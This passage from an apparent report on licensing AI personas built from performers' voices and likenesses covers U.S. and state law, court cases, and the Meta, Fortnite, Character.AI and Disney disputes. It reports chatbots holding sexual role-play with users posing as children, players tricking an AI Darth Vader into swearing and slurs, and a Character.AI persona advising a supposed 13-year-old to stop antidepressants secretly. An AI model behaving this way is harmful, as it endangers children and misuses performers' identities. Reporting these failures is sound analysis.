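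### What makes a licence valid

Since 1 January 2025, California and New York have refused to enforce some vague licences. California's law is AB 2602. New York's is section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law, which the legislature passed as Senate Bill 7676B. Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series* (2025) summarises the conditions, which are nearly the same in both states. A clause that permits a digital replica is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

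- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The contract has no "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in negotiating it.

New York excuses a missing description if the uses are consistent with the contract and the nature of the work.

A clause fails only if every condition holds, so the laws protect fewer people than they might seem to. A star whose lawyer negotiated a licence for "all uses in any medium" gets no help from either law. The assumption is that a lawyer or union will have dealt with the vagueness. They often have, but a lawyer who has never seen a conversational persona may not know what to ask for.

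The condition about work in person is hard to apply to personas. It fits a studio that scans a background actor and later uses the scan instead of hiring the actor again. But nobody could personally answer a million users at once, and the union's own chart describes real-time generation as a function that "actors cannot perform traditionally". An operator could therefore argue that its persona replaces no one's work and that the laws do not apply. The performer could answer that companies used to hire actors to record the voices of their assistants, and that the persona replaces that job. The wording leaves room for the operator's argument, but the performer's reading seems more sensible, since otherwise the laws would not cover the kind of replica that performers can control least.

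The NO FAKES bill before the U.S. Senate would be stricter. A licence would be valid only if it was in writing, was signed and included a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". Hiring a lawyer would not make a vague licence valid. The bill's first version let an authorised representative sign for the performer, but the committee's amended version requires living adults to sign for themselves. A licence from a living adult could last no more than ten years. A licence from anyone under 18 would need a court's approval, could last no more than five years and would end at the person's 18th birthday.

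The bill exempts licences under a union agreement that addresses digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA could therefore keep using its own standards, while performers without a union would depend on the bill's.

### How specific can a description be?

The two state laws and the bill do not define "reasonably specific". This causes little trouble for a film, because the studio can write that a replica of the actor will appear in the flood scene, in costume, for about a minute. But a persona's answers do not exist when the performer signs, so the contract has to describe something other than the answers themselves.

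Operators will probably prefer a short description, such as "the voice of a conversational AI assistant". From this, a performer can learn what the product is and that the dialogue will be unscripted, and the game agreement does not require much more. But a game's genre, plot and characters limit what is likely to come up, while a general assistant has no plot to limit it. A description that fits every possible reply is no more informative to an actor than "any use". This one would cover bedtime stories, medical questions, flirting and arguments about elections, and an actor might happily accept the stories but refuse all the rest.

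A better test is whether the performer could read the description and tell whether a given conversation was within the licence. To pass, a licence would have to state the persona's job and audience, the subjects it covers, and the relationship it may have with a user, such as tutor, friend or romantic partner. It should also state whether the persona may claim to be the performer, and what happens when a user raises a subject that isn't permitted.

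The actor who licensed her voice only for cooking advice could have a contract that specifies recipes, techniques and food safety, for adults, with the product's ordinary voice answering everything else. Some questions would still be hard to classify, such as whether a dessert is suitable for a diabetic, which involves both cooking and medicine. No description will anticipate every question like that, but the law requires only reasonable specificity, so a list that settles most questions and a rule for the doubtful ones should be enough.

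A company selling a general assistant may be unable to list every subject it covers, but it can list the subjects a licence excludes and switch to another voice when a user reaches one. The switch would annoy someone who chose the voice for fun and lost it halfway through a conversation. That annoyance is acceptable for sex, politics or medical advice, but a licence with fifty excluded subjects would make the product tiresome, so performers who want the fee will have to choose the exclusions they care about most.

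### Meta's celebrity voices

Licences that work rarely make the news, so the public cases lean towards failure. In the best-known failure, Meta launched text chatbots based on celebrities in late 2023, after spending millions of dollars on the likenesses of Kendall Jenner, Snoop Dogg, Tom Brady and others. Few people used them, and Meta removed them in less than a year, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

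Meta then tried licensing voices. In *Meta bids millions for celebrity voices in AI race*, published in August 2024, Shaw (2024) reported that the company was offering actors millions of dollars and was in talks with Judi Dench, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key. The negotiations stopped and restarted many times because the two sides could not agree on scope. Meta wanted to use each voice in many ways on a single project for a fixed term, while the actors' representatives wanted stricter limits. It was not yet clear what the product would be, and the ideas under discussion included a digital assistant and a "friend". These are quite different uses of a voice, since people tell a friend things they would not tell an assistant. According to Shaw's sources, Meta had already agreed terms with SAG-AFTRA.

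Meta bought seven voices, including Dench's, Kristen Bell's and that of the wrestler and actor John Cena. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had assured the celebrities it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit conversations.

After learning that some Meta staff thought the system's safeguards were too weak, Journal reporters tested it and published the results in April 2025. They set up accounts for users of different ages and held hundreds of conversations with the official assistant and with user-created personas, as Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users* describes. Chatbots using the licensed voices took part in sexual role-play, including with users who had identified themselves as children. One using Cena's voice did so with a user who had given her age as 14. heise online reported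 that some of this happened on accounts registered to teenagers, which were supposed to have stricter protection.

In another test, a tester asked for a story about a crime. The assistant spoke as Cena himself and invented one in which he was arrested and his career ended after a sexual offence against a 17-year-old. The story used Cena's name and working life as well as his voice. A clause limited to the sound of the voice would not cover this, which is a good reason for a licence to say whether the persona may speak as the performer.

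The assistant also used Bell's voice to play Anna, the princess she voiced in Disney's *Frozen*, in a romantic role-play with a user whose age it gave as 12. Bell could license her own voice but not Anna, who belongs to Disney. Disney demanded that Meta stop "this harmful misuse of our intellectual property" and said it had never authorised such scenarios and never would. Meta need not have planned the combination, because a language model can already imitate Anna, and once it was speaking in Bell's voice a user only had to ask for the character. An operator that licenses a performer's voice therefore also has to block or license the performer's famous roles. Cena and Bell had made no public comment when Information Age reported the story.

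Meta called the Journal's testing manipulative and described the use as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It also removed access to sexual role-play for accounts registered to minors and restricted explicit content in the licensed voices.

Meta had a point about frequency, since the testers were looking for failures and their results cannot show how often ordinary users had such conversations. But that is a weak answer to someone who was told that the company would prevent them. Some people will certainly try to make a publicly available role-playing chatbot with a celebrity's voice talk about sex, so an assurance against sexual use is worth having only if it holds against those people. The speed of the changes also suggests that stricter limits had been possible all along. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly pushed staff to loosen the safeguards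 because the chatbots seemed boring. On the Journal's account, Meta broke its assurance, but the contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether the assurance was a binding term or just something Meta's negotiators said.

### Recordings that became clones

Meta asked for the voices it used, but in two other disputes, performers had sold recordings for an ordinary job and later found that a company had used them to clone their voices.

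The Beijing Internet Court decided *Yin v. Company A* on 23 April 2024, and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, later published a summary. Yin, a voice actor, had made a recording for Company A, which owned it and supplied the audio to Company B. Company B used it to build software that could read any text aloud in Yin's voice. Company C bought the software and built it into its own product. Yin found out when the voice appeared in strangers' short videos, and traced it to Company C.

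The court held that a person's right in their voice extends to an AI version if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise the person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. Company A's ownership of the recording did not entitle it to let anyone clone the voice without Yin's permission, which none of the companies had. The court ordered Companies A and B to pay 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) of the 600,000 Yin had asked for, and Companies B and C to apologise.

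Company C paid no damages, because it had bought the software at a reasonable price and did not know that Yin had never agreed. This is fair to an honest buyer, but it means that a performer may get no money from the company that spread the voice and must depend on somebody further up the supply chain being able to pay.

The New York case began on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers. In 2019 and 2020, anonymous users hired the voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman to record scripts. Both actors asked beforehand what the recordings were for. Lehrman's client said they were for internal, academic research and promised, "The scripts will not be used for anything else". Sage's client said they were test scripts for radio ads and that nobody outside would hear the recordings. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors allege that the clients were an employee and a cofounder of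 Lovo, a company that sells AI voice-overs.

Lehrman and Sage learned about the clones from a podcast whose AI narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo had been selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". The actors allege that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice, which may have put it in thousands of projects. Lovo replied that it had permission, that sales were negligible, and that it had removed both voices. The actors dispute the removal.

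In July 2025 Judge Oetken ruled on Lovo's request to dismiss the case (Oetken, 2025, *Opinion and Order*). At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, so he was deciding which claims the law allows, not what happened. He allowed the contract claims to proceed. Lovo had argued that there was no valid written agreement, but Oetken held that the Fiverr messages were enough because they described the recordings, the price and the limits on use, even though Lovo's people had used screen names. This may be the most useful part of the decision for performers, because a question they ask in a chat before delivering a file can produce an enforceable limit.

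The claims under New York's publicity statute and consumer protection laws also survived. Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights in everything they made, but a subscriber who used the clones commercially could be liable to the actors under the publicity statute. Lovo had therefore misled its customers about what they were buying. The Beijing court spared an innocent buyer from damages, while Oetken's reasoning leaves the buyer at risk of liability. Any operator that rents a voice from a supplier would be wise to ask for the performer's signed consent.

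Most of the federal claims failed. Copyright protects a particular recording, not the qualities of a voice, so a clone that produces new speech in the same voice does not infringe the copyright in the recording. Sage kept one copyright claim because Lovo had allegedly played her original recordings next to the clone in its marketing. Oetken dismissed the trademark claims and the fraud claim, which mostly repeated the complaint that Lovo had broken its contracts. He let the actors refile their claim that training Lovo's general model on their recordings infringed copyright.

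The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo asked the court to dismiss that one as well, and Judge Oetken scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026. On 27 May, Lovo told the court it had filed under Chapter 7, the procedure for liquidating a business (*Notice of Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oetken paused the case the next day. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Those liabilities can include little for the actors, who are suing on behalf of everyone whose voice Lovo used without permission.

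No court has decided whether Lovo broke its promises, and if the actors win, it may have little money left to pay them. A buyer might also pay for the clones. According to SAG-AFTRA's bulletin, anyone who acquires replicas of performers under its independent games contract from a bankrupt company must ask the performers for consent again. Lehrman and Sage had only their Fiverr messages with Lovo, so they would probably have to rely on New York's publicity statute against a new owner.

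## What do studios require of AI versions of their characters?

Lehrman and Sage were trying to protect their own voices. A famous character has an owner as well as a performer, usually a studio that has spent decades telling other companies what its characters may do. Disney publicly complained after Kristen Bell's licensed voice was used to play Anna in a romantic scene with a supposed 12-year-old.

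### What a studio protects in a character

Copyright gives a studio the exclusive right to make new works with a character if the character is distinctive enough. In a 2015 case about replica Batmobiles, the Ninth Circuit held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable wherever it appears, and contain some unique element of expression. Darth Vader easily meets this test, which excludes stock characters such as the hard-drinking detective. An operator that ran an AI Vader without a licence would struggle to defend it except as parody.

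Trademark law protects a character's name and look as a sign of who stands behind a product. In the United States, a trademark owner that lets other companies use its mark without controlling the quality of what they sell can lose the mark, because a court may treat it as abandoned. A studio that licensed a chatbot of its character and never checked the replies would risk losing its trademark as well as being embarrassed.

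Studios nearly always keep their character licences private. The best look at one came from the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which exposed Sony's 2011 agreement with Marvel for the Spider-Man films. The agreement listed traits that Sony could not change. Spider-Man could not torture anyone, or kill except in defence of himself or others. He could not smoke, abuse alcohol, sell drugs or swear beyond what a PG-13 film allows. Peter Parker also had to be white and heterosexual, which looks bad now. But the list is clearly written, and much of it could go into a persona's prompt almost unchanged.

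Some owners publish rules, mostly for fans. In 2016 CBS and Paramount issued guidelines for *Star Trek* fan films, after suing the makers of one. A fan film has to be suitable for families, without profanity, nudity, drugs, alcohol or tobacco. Nobody who has worked on an official *Star Trek* production may take part, so a fan film about Captain Kirk can't include William Shatner.

The closest human precedent for an AI character is probably the costumed performer at a theme park, who improvises with strangers, many of them children. Disney does not publish its rules for these performers. Former performers say that the person in the Mickey Mouse costume stays silent and never takes the head off where guests can see. A performer playing Cinderella talks freely, but only about things Cinderella would know, so a guest who mentions a phone may get a puzzled look. An attendant stands nearby and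 can end the conversation if it goes wrong. Disney also prefers that guests not think about the performer. In 2015 the performers' union in Florida objected to a rule that barred performers from telling people online which characters they played.

The studio can also approve a finished film, toy or scripted game before anyone buys it. It cannot approve an AI character's conversations in advance, so it has to rely on the written rules and on software in place of the attendant.

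### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to *Fortnite* that players could recruit to their squad and talk to aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 converted them to speech in a clone of James Earl Jones's voice.

Jones had died the previous September. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Replica* describes a 2022 agreement he signed that let Lucasfilm, the Disney-owned studio behind *Star Wars*, replicate his voice for future uses of Darth Vader. The replicas of that period, which the Ukrainian company Respeecher made from archive recordings, spoke scripted lines. The agreement is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentioned an AI Vader that would generate its own lines. Jones signed it before ChatGPT was released and may never have considered that possibility.

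According to Disney, Epic built the feature "in close consultation" with Jones's family. The family hoped it would let old and new fans enjoy the character, and said Jones had felt that Vader's voice was inseparable from *Star Wars* and had wanted fans of all ages to keep hearing it. This is good evidence that he wanted the voice to continue, but weaker evidence of how he would have felt about strangers choosing what Vader talks about.

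Disney's announcement lists several protections. Players under 13, or under their country's digital age of consent if that is higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. Players could report anything he said. Epic processed the audio of each conversation to produce the reply but did not keep the recording or a transcript.

Within hours, players had Vader swearing and using slurs. In one widely shared clip, he repeated a streamer's swear word while scolding her for it. In another, he dismissed Spanish as a language for smugglers. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes of the swearing. PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* describes the fix as aimed at stopping players from tricking Vader into more swearing.

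Half an hour is very quick for a game with millions of players, but the clips were already online, in Jones's voice, and a software update could not remove them. The two clips also need different fixes. A filter that blocks certain words can catch the first, even when no offense is intended. It would miss the remark about Spanish, which contained no forbidden word and was quite in character, since Vader is contemptuous of other people's customs. Guidelines for Mickey Mouse can require him to be both consistent and kind. For a villain, the studio has to decide how nasty he may be to a real twelve-year-old, and the films don't settle this because he insults only other characters in them.

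Keeping no transcripts was good for players, especially children, but it also meant that Jones's family could not review what Vader had said.

### The labour charge

On the Monday after Vader's arrival, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and private employers. SAG-AFTRA's *Charge Against Employer* (2025) names Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had agreed to the union's terms for *Fortnite*. The union accuses Llama of changing working conditions without notice or a chance to bargain, by using AI voices to "replace bargaining unit work", meaning jobs for which the union negotiates.

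In its public statement, SAG-AFTRA defended the performers "who previously did the work of matching Darth Vader's iconic rhythm and tone". Its complaint was not made on Jones's behalf and did not concern the swearing, and the statement celebrated the right of members and their estates to control digital replicas. Jones rarely voiced Vader in games, so actors such as Scott Lawrence and Matt Sloan did, and a good clone of Jones's voice removes the need for them. TheWrap reported the union's position that a company must bargain over such a replica even when it has the dead actor's consent.

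This seems right in principle. Jones could give away his own voice, but he could not waive Lawrence's or Sloan's interest in the work. It is harder to say whether Llama broke the law. Llama could have argued, as an operator might under the California and New York laws, that live conversation replaces nobody's work, and the union could have pointed to the soundalikes. The law firm Proskauer said the dispute was about process, since Llama might have been free to use the same voice if it had negotiated first.

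The charge apparently ended without a ruling. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relays posts on X from 31 July 2025 that the union had withdrawn it. This is weak evidence, as one of the posts came from an account known for *Fortnite* leaks and neither side had confirmed it. But the timing is plausible. Three weeks earlier, union members had approved the video game agreement, ending a strike of nearly a year, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The agreement set terms for live AI dialogue, so the union had less need of a test case. A withdrawal would leave open whether an employer must bargain before replacing a soundalike with a clone of the original voice.

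### Epic's rules for people who build their own characters

Epic then gave similar technology to the public. People can build and publish their own games, called islands, inside *Fortnite*, and Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced Conversations, a tool for adding talking characters to them. The creator describes a character in a prompt, chooses a voice, and can let the character's answers affect the game, for example by opening a castle gate to a player who argues well. Epic released the tool as an experiment in April 2026 and planned to let creators publish islands with it from 30 July. The first version used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write the replies. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* describes a later version that runs on models Epic hosts itself and still uses ElevenLabs for speech.

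Unlike Epic's agreement with Disney, the rules for creators are public. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) added three prohibitions for Conversations. A creator must not:

- design a persona to give medical or mental health guidance;
- create a persona that acts as a date, romantic partner or other intimate companion;
- try to get round Epic's safety systems, including by designing the persona to do so.

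The persona must also suit the island's age rating. Under the older rules, which still apply, creators may not impersonate celebrities or refer to alcohol or drugs, though they can use occasional mild profanity. Epic can ban the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

The new prohibitions mostly concern what the creator designs. They bar a creator from building a therapist, but not a talking banana that an unhappy player confides in. Once players are talking to a character, Epic relies on filters and safety instructions around the model. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, for instance, the character directs them to professional help. Epic still stores no audio, but it now receives a text log of the exchange when a player reports a character. That is a sensible compromise between keeping everything and keeping nothing, but it works only if somebody objects to the remark, and a player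 who deliberately coaxed a slur out of a character is unlikely to report it.

Epic treats characters that belong to other companies much more strictly. Creators can build islands with material from LEGO, *Squid Game*, the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles and other brands, each under its own published rules. But Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* says that Conversations does not work on brand islands. Epic gives no reason, but after the Vader clips, a toy company might not want its characters to improvise.

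Epic has made ready-to-use voices and personalities for 36 of its own characters. Creators cannot edit 17 of them, including Peely and Midas, but can add to or completely rewrite the personalities of the other 19. This protects Epic's best-known characters from changes by creators, as a studio would want. It protects the actors whose recordings are used for the editable characters less, because a creator can give the voice an entirely new personality, subject only to the general rules.

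Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) describes those actors as independent professionals who agreed to have their performances used to develop voice models for these characters. Epic has not said whether they belong to a union, as the technology site tbreak pointed out, and it has not published their contracts. The actors are also new to the parts. Epic called it a "next step" to approach the guilds and the actors who had already voiced characters in the main game. This is an improvement on the Vader launch for the people whose voices Epic clones, but the original cast are in roughly the position of Vader's soundalikes, because characters they had played now talk in somebody else's voice.

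### Disney's demand to Character.AI

Disney has treated unlicensed personas differently from the one it approved. Character.AI runs a website where users create chatbots and talk to other people's, and by 2025 the chatbots included Elsa, Moana, Spider-Man and Vader. In September 2025 Disney's lawyers demanded that the company stop. They accused it of "freeriding off the goodwill of Disney's famous marks and brands" and of infringing Disney's copyrights, and said some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative or otherwise dangerous to children.

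Some evidence supported the second complaint. Earlier that month, two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had published the results of 50 hours of conversations between Character.AI's chatbots and adults posing as children. One chatbot, playing Rey from the *Star Wars* films, advised a supposed 13-year-old on how to stop taking prescribed antidepressants without her parents noticing.

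Character.AI removed the characters Disney had complained about, though reporters could still find Hannah Montana at first. The company said it was up to rights holders to decide how people interact with their property. In November it also stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, but that followed lawsuits from families and pressure from regulators, and had little to do with Disney's complaint.

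The demand worked without a trial. Disney could make it because it owns the copyright in Rey. Most people picture Rey as Daisy Ridley, who played her, and Ridley has at least as much reason as Disney to dislike that conversation about antidepressants. But she owns no part of the copyright. She could have relied only on her own publicity rights, and would have had to show that the chatbot used her identity as well as the character's.

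### What Disney licensed to OpenAI

In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI that would let people make short videos of its characters with Sora and pictures of them with ChatGPT. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence covered more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" and their costumes, props and vehicles, but excluded "any talent likenesses or voices".

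The list of characters shows how Disney intended to leave performers out. Mickey Mouse, Groot and Yoda have no actor's face to copy, and Vader and the stormtroopers wear helmets. Han Solo, Leia and Captain America have famous faces, but Disney offered only animated or illustrated versions of them. A user could therefore have made a Vader that was silent or had a different voice, whereas the voice was the main attraction of *Fortnite*'s Vader.

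The announcement gave few details about what the characters could do. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists sex, drugs, alcohol and meetings with other companies' characters among the restricted subjects. These restrictions reflect much the same worries as the Spider-Man contract and the *Star Trek* guidelines. The full terms never became public, and the two companies had not yet negotiated the definitive agreements when Disney announced the deal.

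The partnership between Disney and OpenAI ended too soon to test any of this properly. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down the partnership (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). Disney dropped its planned investment but said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms" (ScreenHub, *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora*). OpenAI was simplifying its products, so the end of the deal is not evidence that the rules for the characters had failed.

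Leaving performers out was prudent and is a good model for other studios, but it may not have been enough. A drawing of Han Solo has to be recognisable to be of any use to a fan, and a recognisable one will probably look something like Harrison Ford.

### The robots in the airport bar

George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who played Norm and Cliff, the regulars at the end of the bar in the television comedy *Cheers*, spent most of the 1990s in court over this problem. Paramount owned the show and licensed Host International to open *Cheers* bars in airports. Host put two animatronic robots on the bar stools, one heavier than the other, and called them Bob and Hank. The actors had not agreed to this, and they sued in 1993.

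Host argued that the copyright owner had licensed it to use the characters, and that federal copyright law overrode the actors' state-law claims. The trial judge compared the robots with the actors in court and ruled for Host on the simpler ground that there was no resemblance, except that one robot, like one plaintiff, was heavier than the other.

In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. After inspecting the robots, the judges thought a jury might reasonably see a likeness to the actors. They also rejected the copyright argument. A claim to own Norm and Cliff would have conflicted with Paramount's rights, but the actors were claiming only their own faces and bodies. The court said an actor does not lose control over the commercial use of those "by portraying a fictional character". Paramount could license the bar, the name and the characters, but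 Host still needed the actors' permission if its robots looked like them.

Alex Kozinski, who had dissented in Vanna White's case, dissented again when the court refused to rehear this one. He objected that copyright is supposed to let an owner make new works from old ones, yet viewers can hardly picture Norm without picturing Wendt. If every reminder of an actor gives that actor a claim, a studio may not be able to use its own character, or even recast the part. Kozinski asked whether Warner Bros. could still use Rhett Butler without reminding people of Clark Gable.

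The law should let a new actor play Norm in a new way, even if the performance may remind people of Wendt. Otherwise the first performer could block recasting for life. This argument is much weaker when a studio copies the performer. Studios can tell new stories about Vader without James Earl Jones's exact voice, as games had done with soundalikes for years, and a company that clones his voice anyway is taking something that belonged to him. Host eventually settled with the actors, so no jury decided how closely its robots resembled them.

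*Back to the Future Part II* (1989) is an earlier, clearer example. The producers could not agree terms with Crispin Glover, who had played the hero's father, so they gave the part to another actor and fitted him with prosthetics made from a mould of Glover's face. Glover sued, and the case settled for a reported $760,000. The producers had the right to use the character and recast the part, but those rights did not clearly cover copying Glover's face.

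A studio can avoid this trouble by having performers sign over the use of their likeness in the role, and many contracts do. The studio's permission may then settle the legal question, though California and New York limit vague replica clauses. Older contracts are less reliable, because a 1970s clause about dolls and lunchboxes doesn't make clear whether the actor agreed to an AI version that holds conversations. A performer without a helpful contract cannot rely on copyright either. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), an actress had played a small part in what she thought was an adventure film, and the producer dubbed over her lines to make her appear to insult the Prophet Muhammad. Although she received death threats, the Ninth Circuit held that she had no copyright in her performance.

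Even with a perfect contract, the studio's guidelines cover only what the studio cares about. James Earl Jones had a severe stutter as a child and barely spoke for about eight years, and as an adult he talked about it openly. Suppose a player with a stutter speaks to Vader, and Vader mocks him for it. The reply contains no swearing, sex or alcohol, and cruelty about weakness is in character. Disney might well object if it heard about the exchange, but guidelines about Darth Vader are unlikely to include a rule against it, because that rule would have to come from someone thinking about Jones.

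## What is owed when consent is withdrawn, the licence ends or the person dies?

A living person can change their mind about a persona, and a licence can run out. Death is less clear-cut, because the permission may continue under someone else's control. James Earl Jones gave permission in 2022 for AI to recreate his Darth Vader voice. He died two years later, before an AI Vader began answering players in Fortnite, so he could not reconsider.

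Whatever the reason, an operator can stop new conversations at once by switching the persona off. Deleting the recordings and the voice clone takes more work, and nobody can retrieve every copy that people have saved of what the persona said.

### When someone changes their mind

Someone who built a replica of themselves on a subscription service can usually close the account, but an actor who took a fee for a five-year licence generally can't leave early unless the contract allows it. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time. That right doesn't apply when a company relies on its contract with the person instead of on consent, as it often can.

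It would be unfair to let a performer take a million dollars and withdraw the next week. But it also seems harsh to hold performers to a licence when they couldn't have known at signing what the persona would say. French copyright law has a workable compromise. An author can withdraw a published book even after selling the rights, as long as the author compensates the publisher first. A persona licence could work the same way, with the performer repaying the unused part of the fee and covering the operator's reasonable costs. If the operator has broken the licence, the performer should owe nothing.

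The two sides also need to agree how quickly the persona must stop. ElevenLabs lets people who share a clone in its public voice library choose a notice period, during which customers who already use the voice can keep it. This helps a publisher halfway through an audiobook, but a persona that has started insulting people in the performer's voice should stop the same day. Some users will have grown attached to the persona, and the operator can at least warn them and let them keep using the assistant with its ordinary voice.

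### What deletion can reach

The recordings, the clone, the prompt and the knowledge base are ordinary files, which a company can erase along with its logs and backups. Erasing a voice is harder if the company also used the recordings to train a general speech model. Each recording slightly changes an enormous number of the model's numerical values, and nobody can pick out the changes that came from one voice. The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without those recordings, which is expensive. "Unlearning" methods are cheaper, but it is hard to prove that they have removed everything.

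Binker Cosen argues that this makes revocable consent more a promise that customers have to take on trust than "a technical guarantee". Replica services can be careful about consent at the start, and may ask customers to read a statement aloud to prove who they are. But they often also ask for permission to use the same recordings to improve their other models. A customer who later wants to withdraw only that second permission may have to give up the replica too. Deletion, where a service offers it, typically covers the replica in the customer's account and sometimes the recordings. The customer can see that the replica has gone, but can't inspect the other models. A lawsuit may not help either, because the plaintiff usually has to survive an early motion to dismiss before getting access to the company's systems, where the evidence is.

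The terms of Synthesia, the video avatar company, fit this account. As Binker Cosen summarises them, Synthesia commits to deleting custom avatars when a customer deletes their user account, subject to legal limits. The promise is clear but covers only the avatar, so a customer would still have to trust the company about anything its other models had learned from the footage. Synthesia also reserves the right not to keep an avatar after the contract ends, which could hurt a customer who wants the replica to survive, such as someone losing the ability to speak.

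Companies have broken promises to delete people's data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, and then kept them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Customers couldn't check whether the company had kept its promise, but a regulator with legal powers could. A performer with a good lawyer could ask for a licence that requires an outside audit and a fixed payment for every recording the company fails to erase.

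Even complete deletion does little to stop a stranger from cloning the voice again. A few seconds of audio are enough for a convincing clone, so anyone with a copy of an actor's film can make one within hours. The operator should therefore also promise not to rebuild the persona, and should pass the withdrawal on to every business customer that has the voice.

### When the term runs out

Expiry ought to be the simplest ending, because both sides knew the date when they signed. The NO FAKES bill would cap a living adult's licence at ten years. Under the U.S. Senate's text, however, a replica already embodied in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission "may continue to be utilized" after the licence expires or terminates, if the use was authorised and stays consistent with the licence's terms.

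This is clearly right for films. A studio that licensed a replica for one scene should not have to cut the scene ten years later, and the actor agreed to the licence knowing that films last.

A persona is never finished in that way. A phone call with a persona is arguably a "transmission", so an operator might claim that it can keep taking calls in the same voice, on the same subjects, for ever. That reading would make the ten-year limit nearly useless for personas. A court would probably hold that the exception protects replies the persona gave during the term, and that each later reply is a new replica which no current licence covers. On that view, a recorded conversation could stay online, but the persona would have to stop giving new replies. The bill doesn't spell this out, but a sentence excluding systems that generate new speech from the exception would fix that.

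Meanwhile, performers can protect themselves in the contract, because the exception allows only uses consistent with the licence. A clause could end live conversation on the last day of the licence, require the operator to delete the clone then, and let users keep what they saved but bar the operator from using that material in advertising.

### How long rights last after death

American publicity rights vary even more after death than during life. The bill would set a national rule for realistic replicas, alongside state laws such as California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, and New York's 2021 statute.

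| | How long after death | Whom it covers | Which replicas need permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES bill | 10 years, then renewals of 5 years each, up to 70 | Everyone | Realistic replicas of voice or appearance, apart from the excluded uses |
| California | 70 years | People whose identity had commercial value when they died, or because they died | Realistic replicas in expressive audiovisual works and sound recordings |
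| New York | 40 years | Performers, and others whose identity had commercial value, who lived in the state and died on or after 29 May 2021 | Replicas of performers, mainly in films and music |

New York at first let producers use a replica of a dead performer if they added a clear disclaimer. Legislators tightened the law in December 2025 to require the heirs' consent.

AB 1836 sets minimum damages of $10,000, but its drafters had films and songs in mind. A live phone call that nobody records may be neither an audiovisual work nor a sound recording. The older parts of both state laws also protect a dead person's name on products and in advertising, which could help against a typed persona. But New York's law does not cover Carl Sagan, one of the experts Grammarly used without their knowledge, because he lived in the state but died in 1996, 25 years too early.

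The bill lets a rights holder keep the right beyond ten years only by showing "active and authorized public use" of the voice or likeness during the previous two years and filing a notice with the Copyright Office. A family that wants nobody to use a dead father's voice or likeness would therefore have to allow some public use to keep the right to stop strangers. The committee's amended version solves this for stars by counting any film or recording still on sale as public use. But if a schoolteacher dies at 40 with no films or recordings on sale, her children could lose the right while they are still at school.

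The bill would also cover people who died at least ten years before it became law, but their estates would have to register within 90 days of its effective date and show recent authorised use. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so his estate could keep the right until 2038 at the latest, 70 years after his death.

### Dead public figures on Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora shows what happens without such a rule. When it launched on 30 September 2025 (OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025)), it was supposed to show living people only with their permission, but the dead had no such protection. According to Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission*, OpenAI tightened its rules after living celebrities complained but still allowed depictions of dead ones. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking, among others. Some of the King videos showed him using racist language,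 according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

In mid-October OpenAI stopped users from depicting King, after his estate asked it to. In a joint statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), OpenAI and the estate acknowledged free speech interests in showing historical figures but said that public figures or their families should have the final say over the use of their likeness. Other estates could now make the same request. It was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure, or whether OpenAI would decide each request separately.

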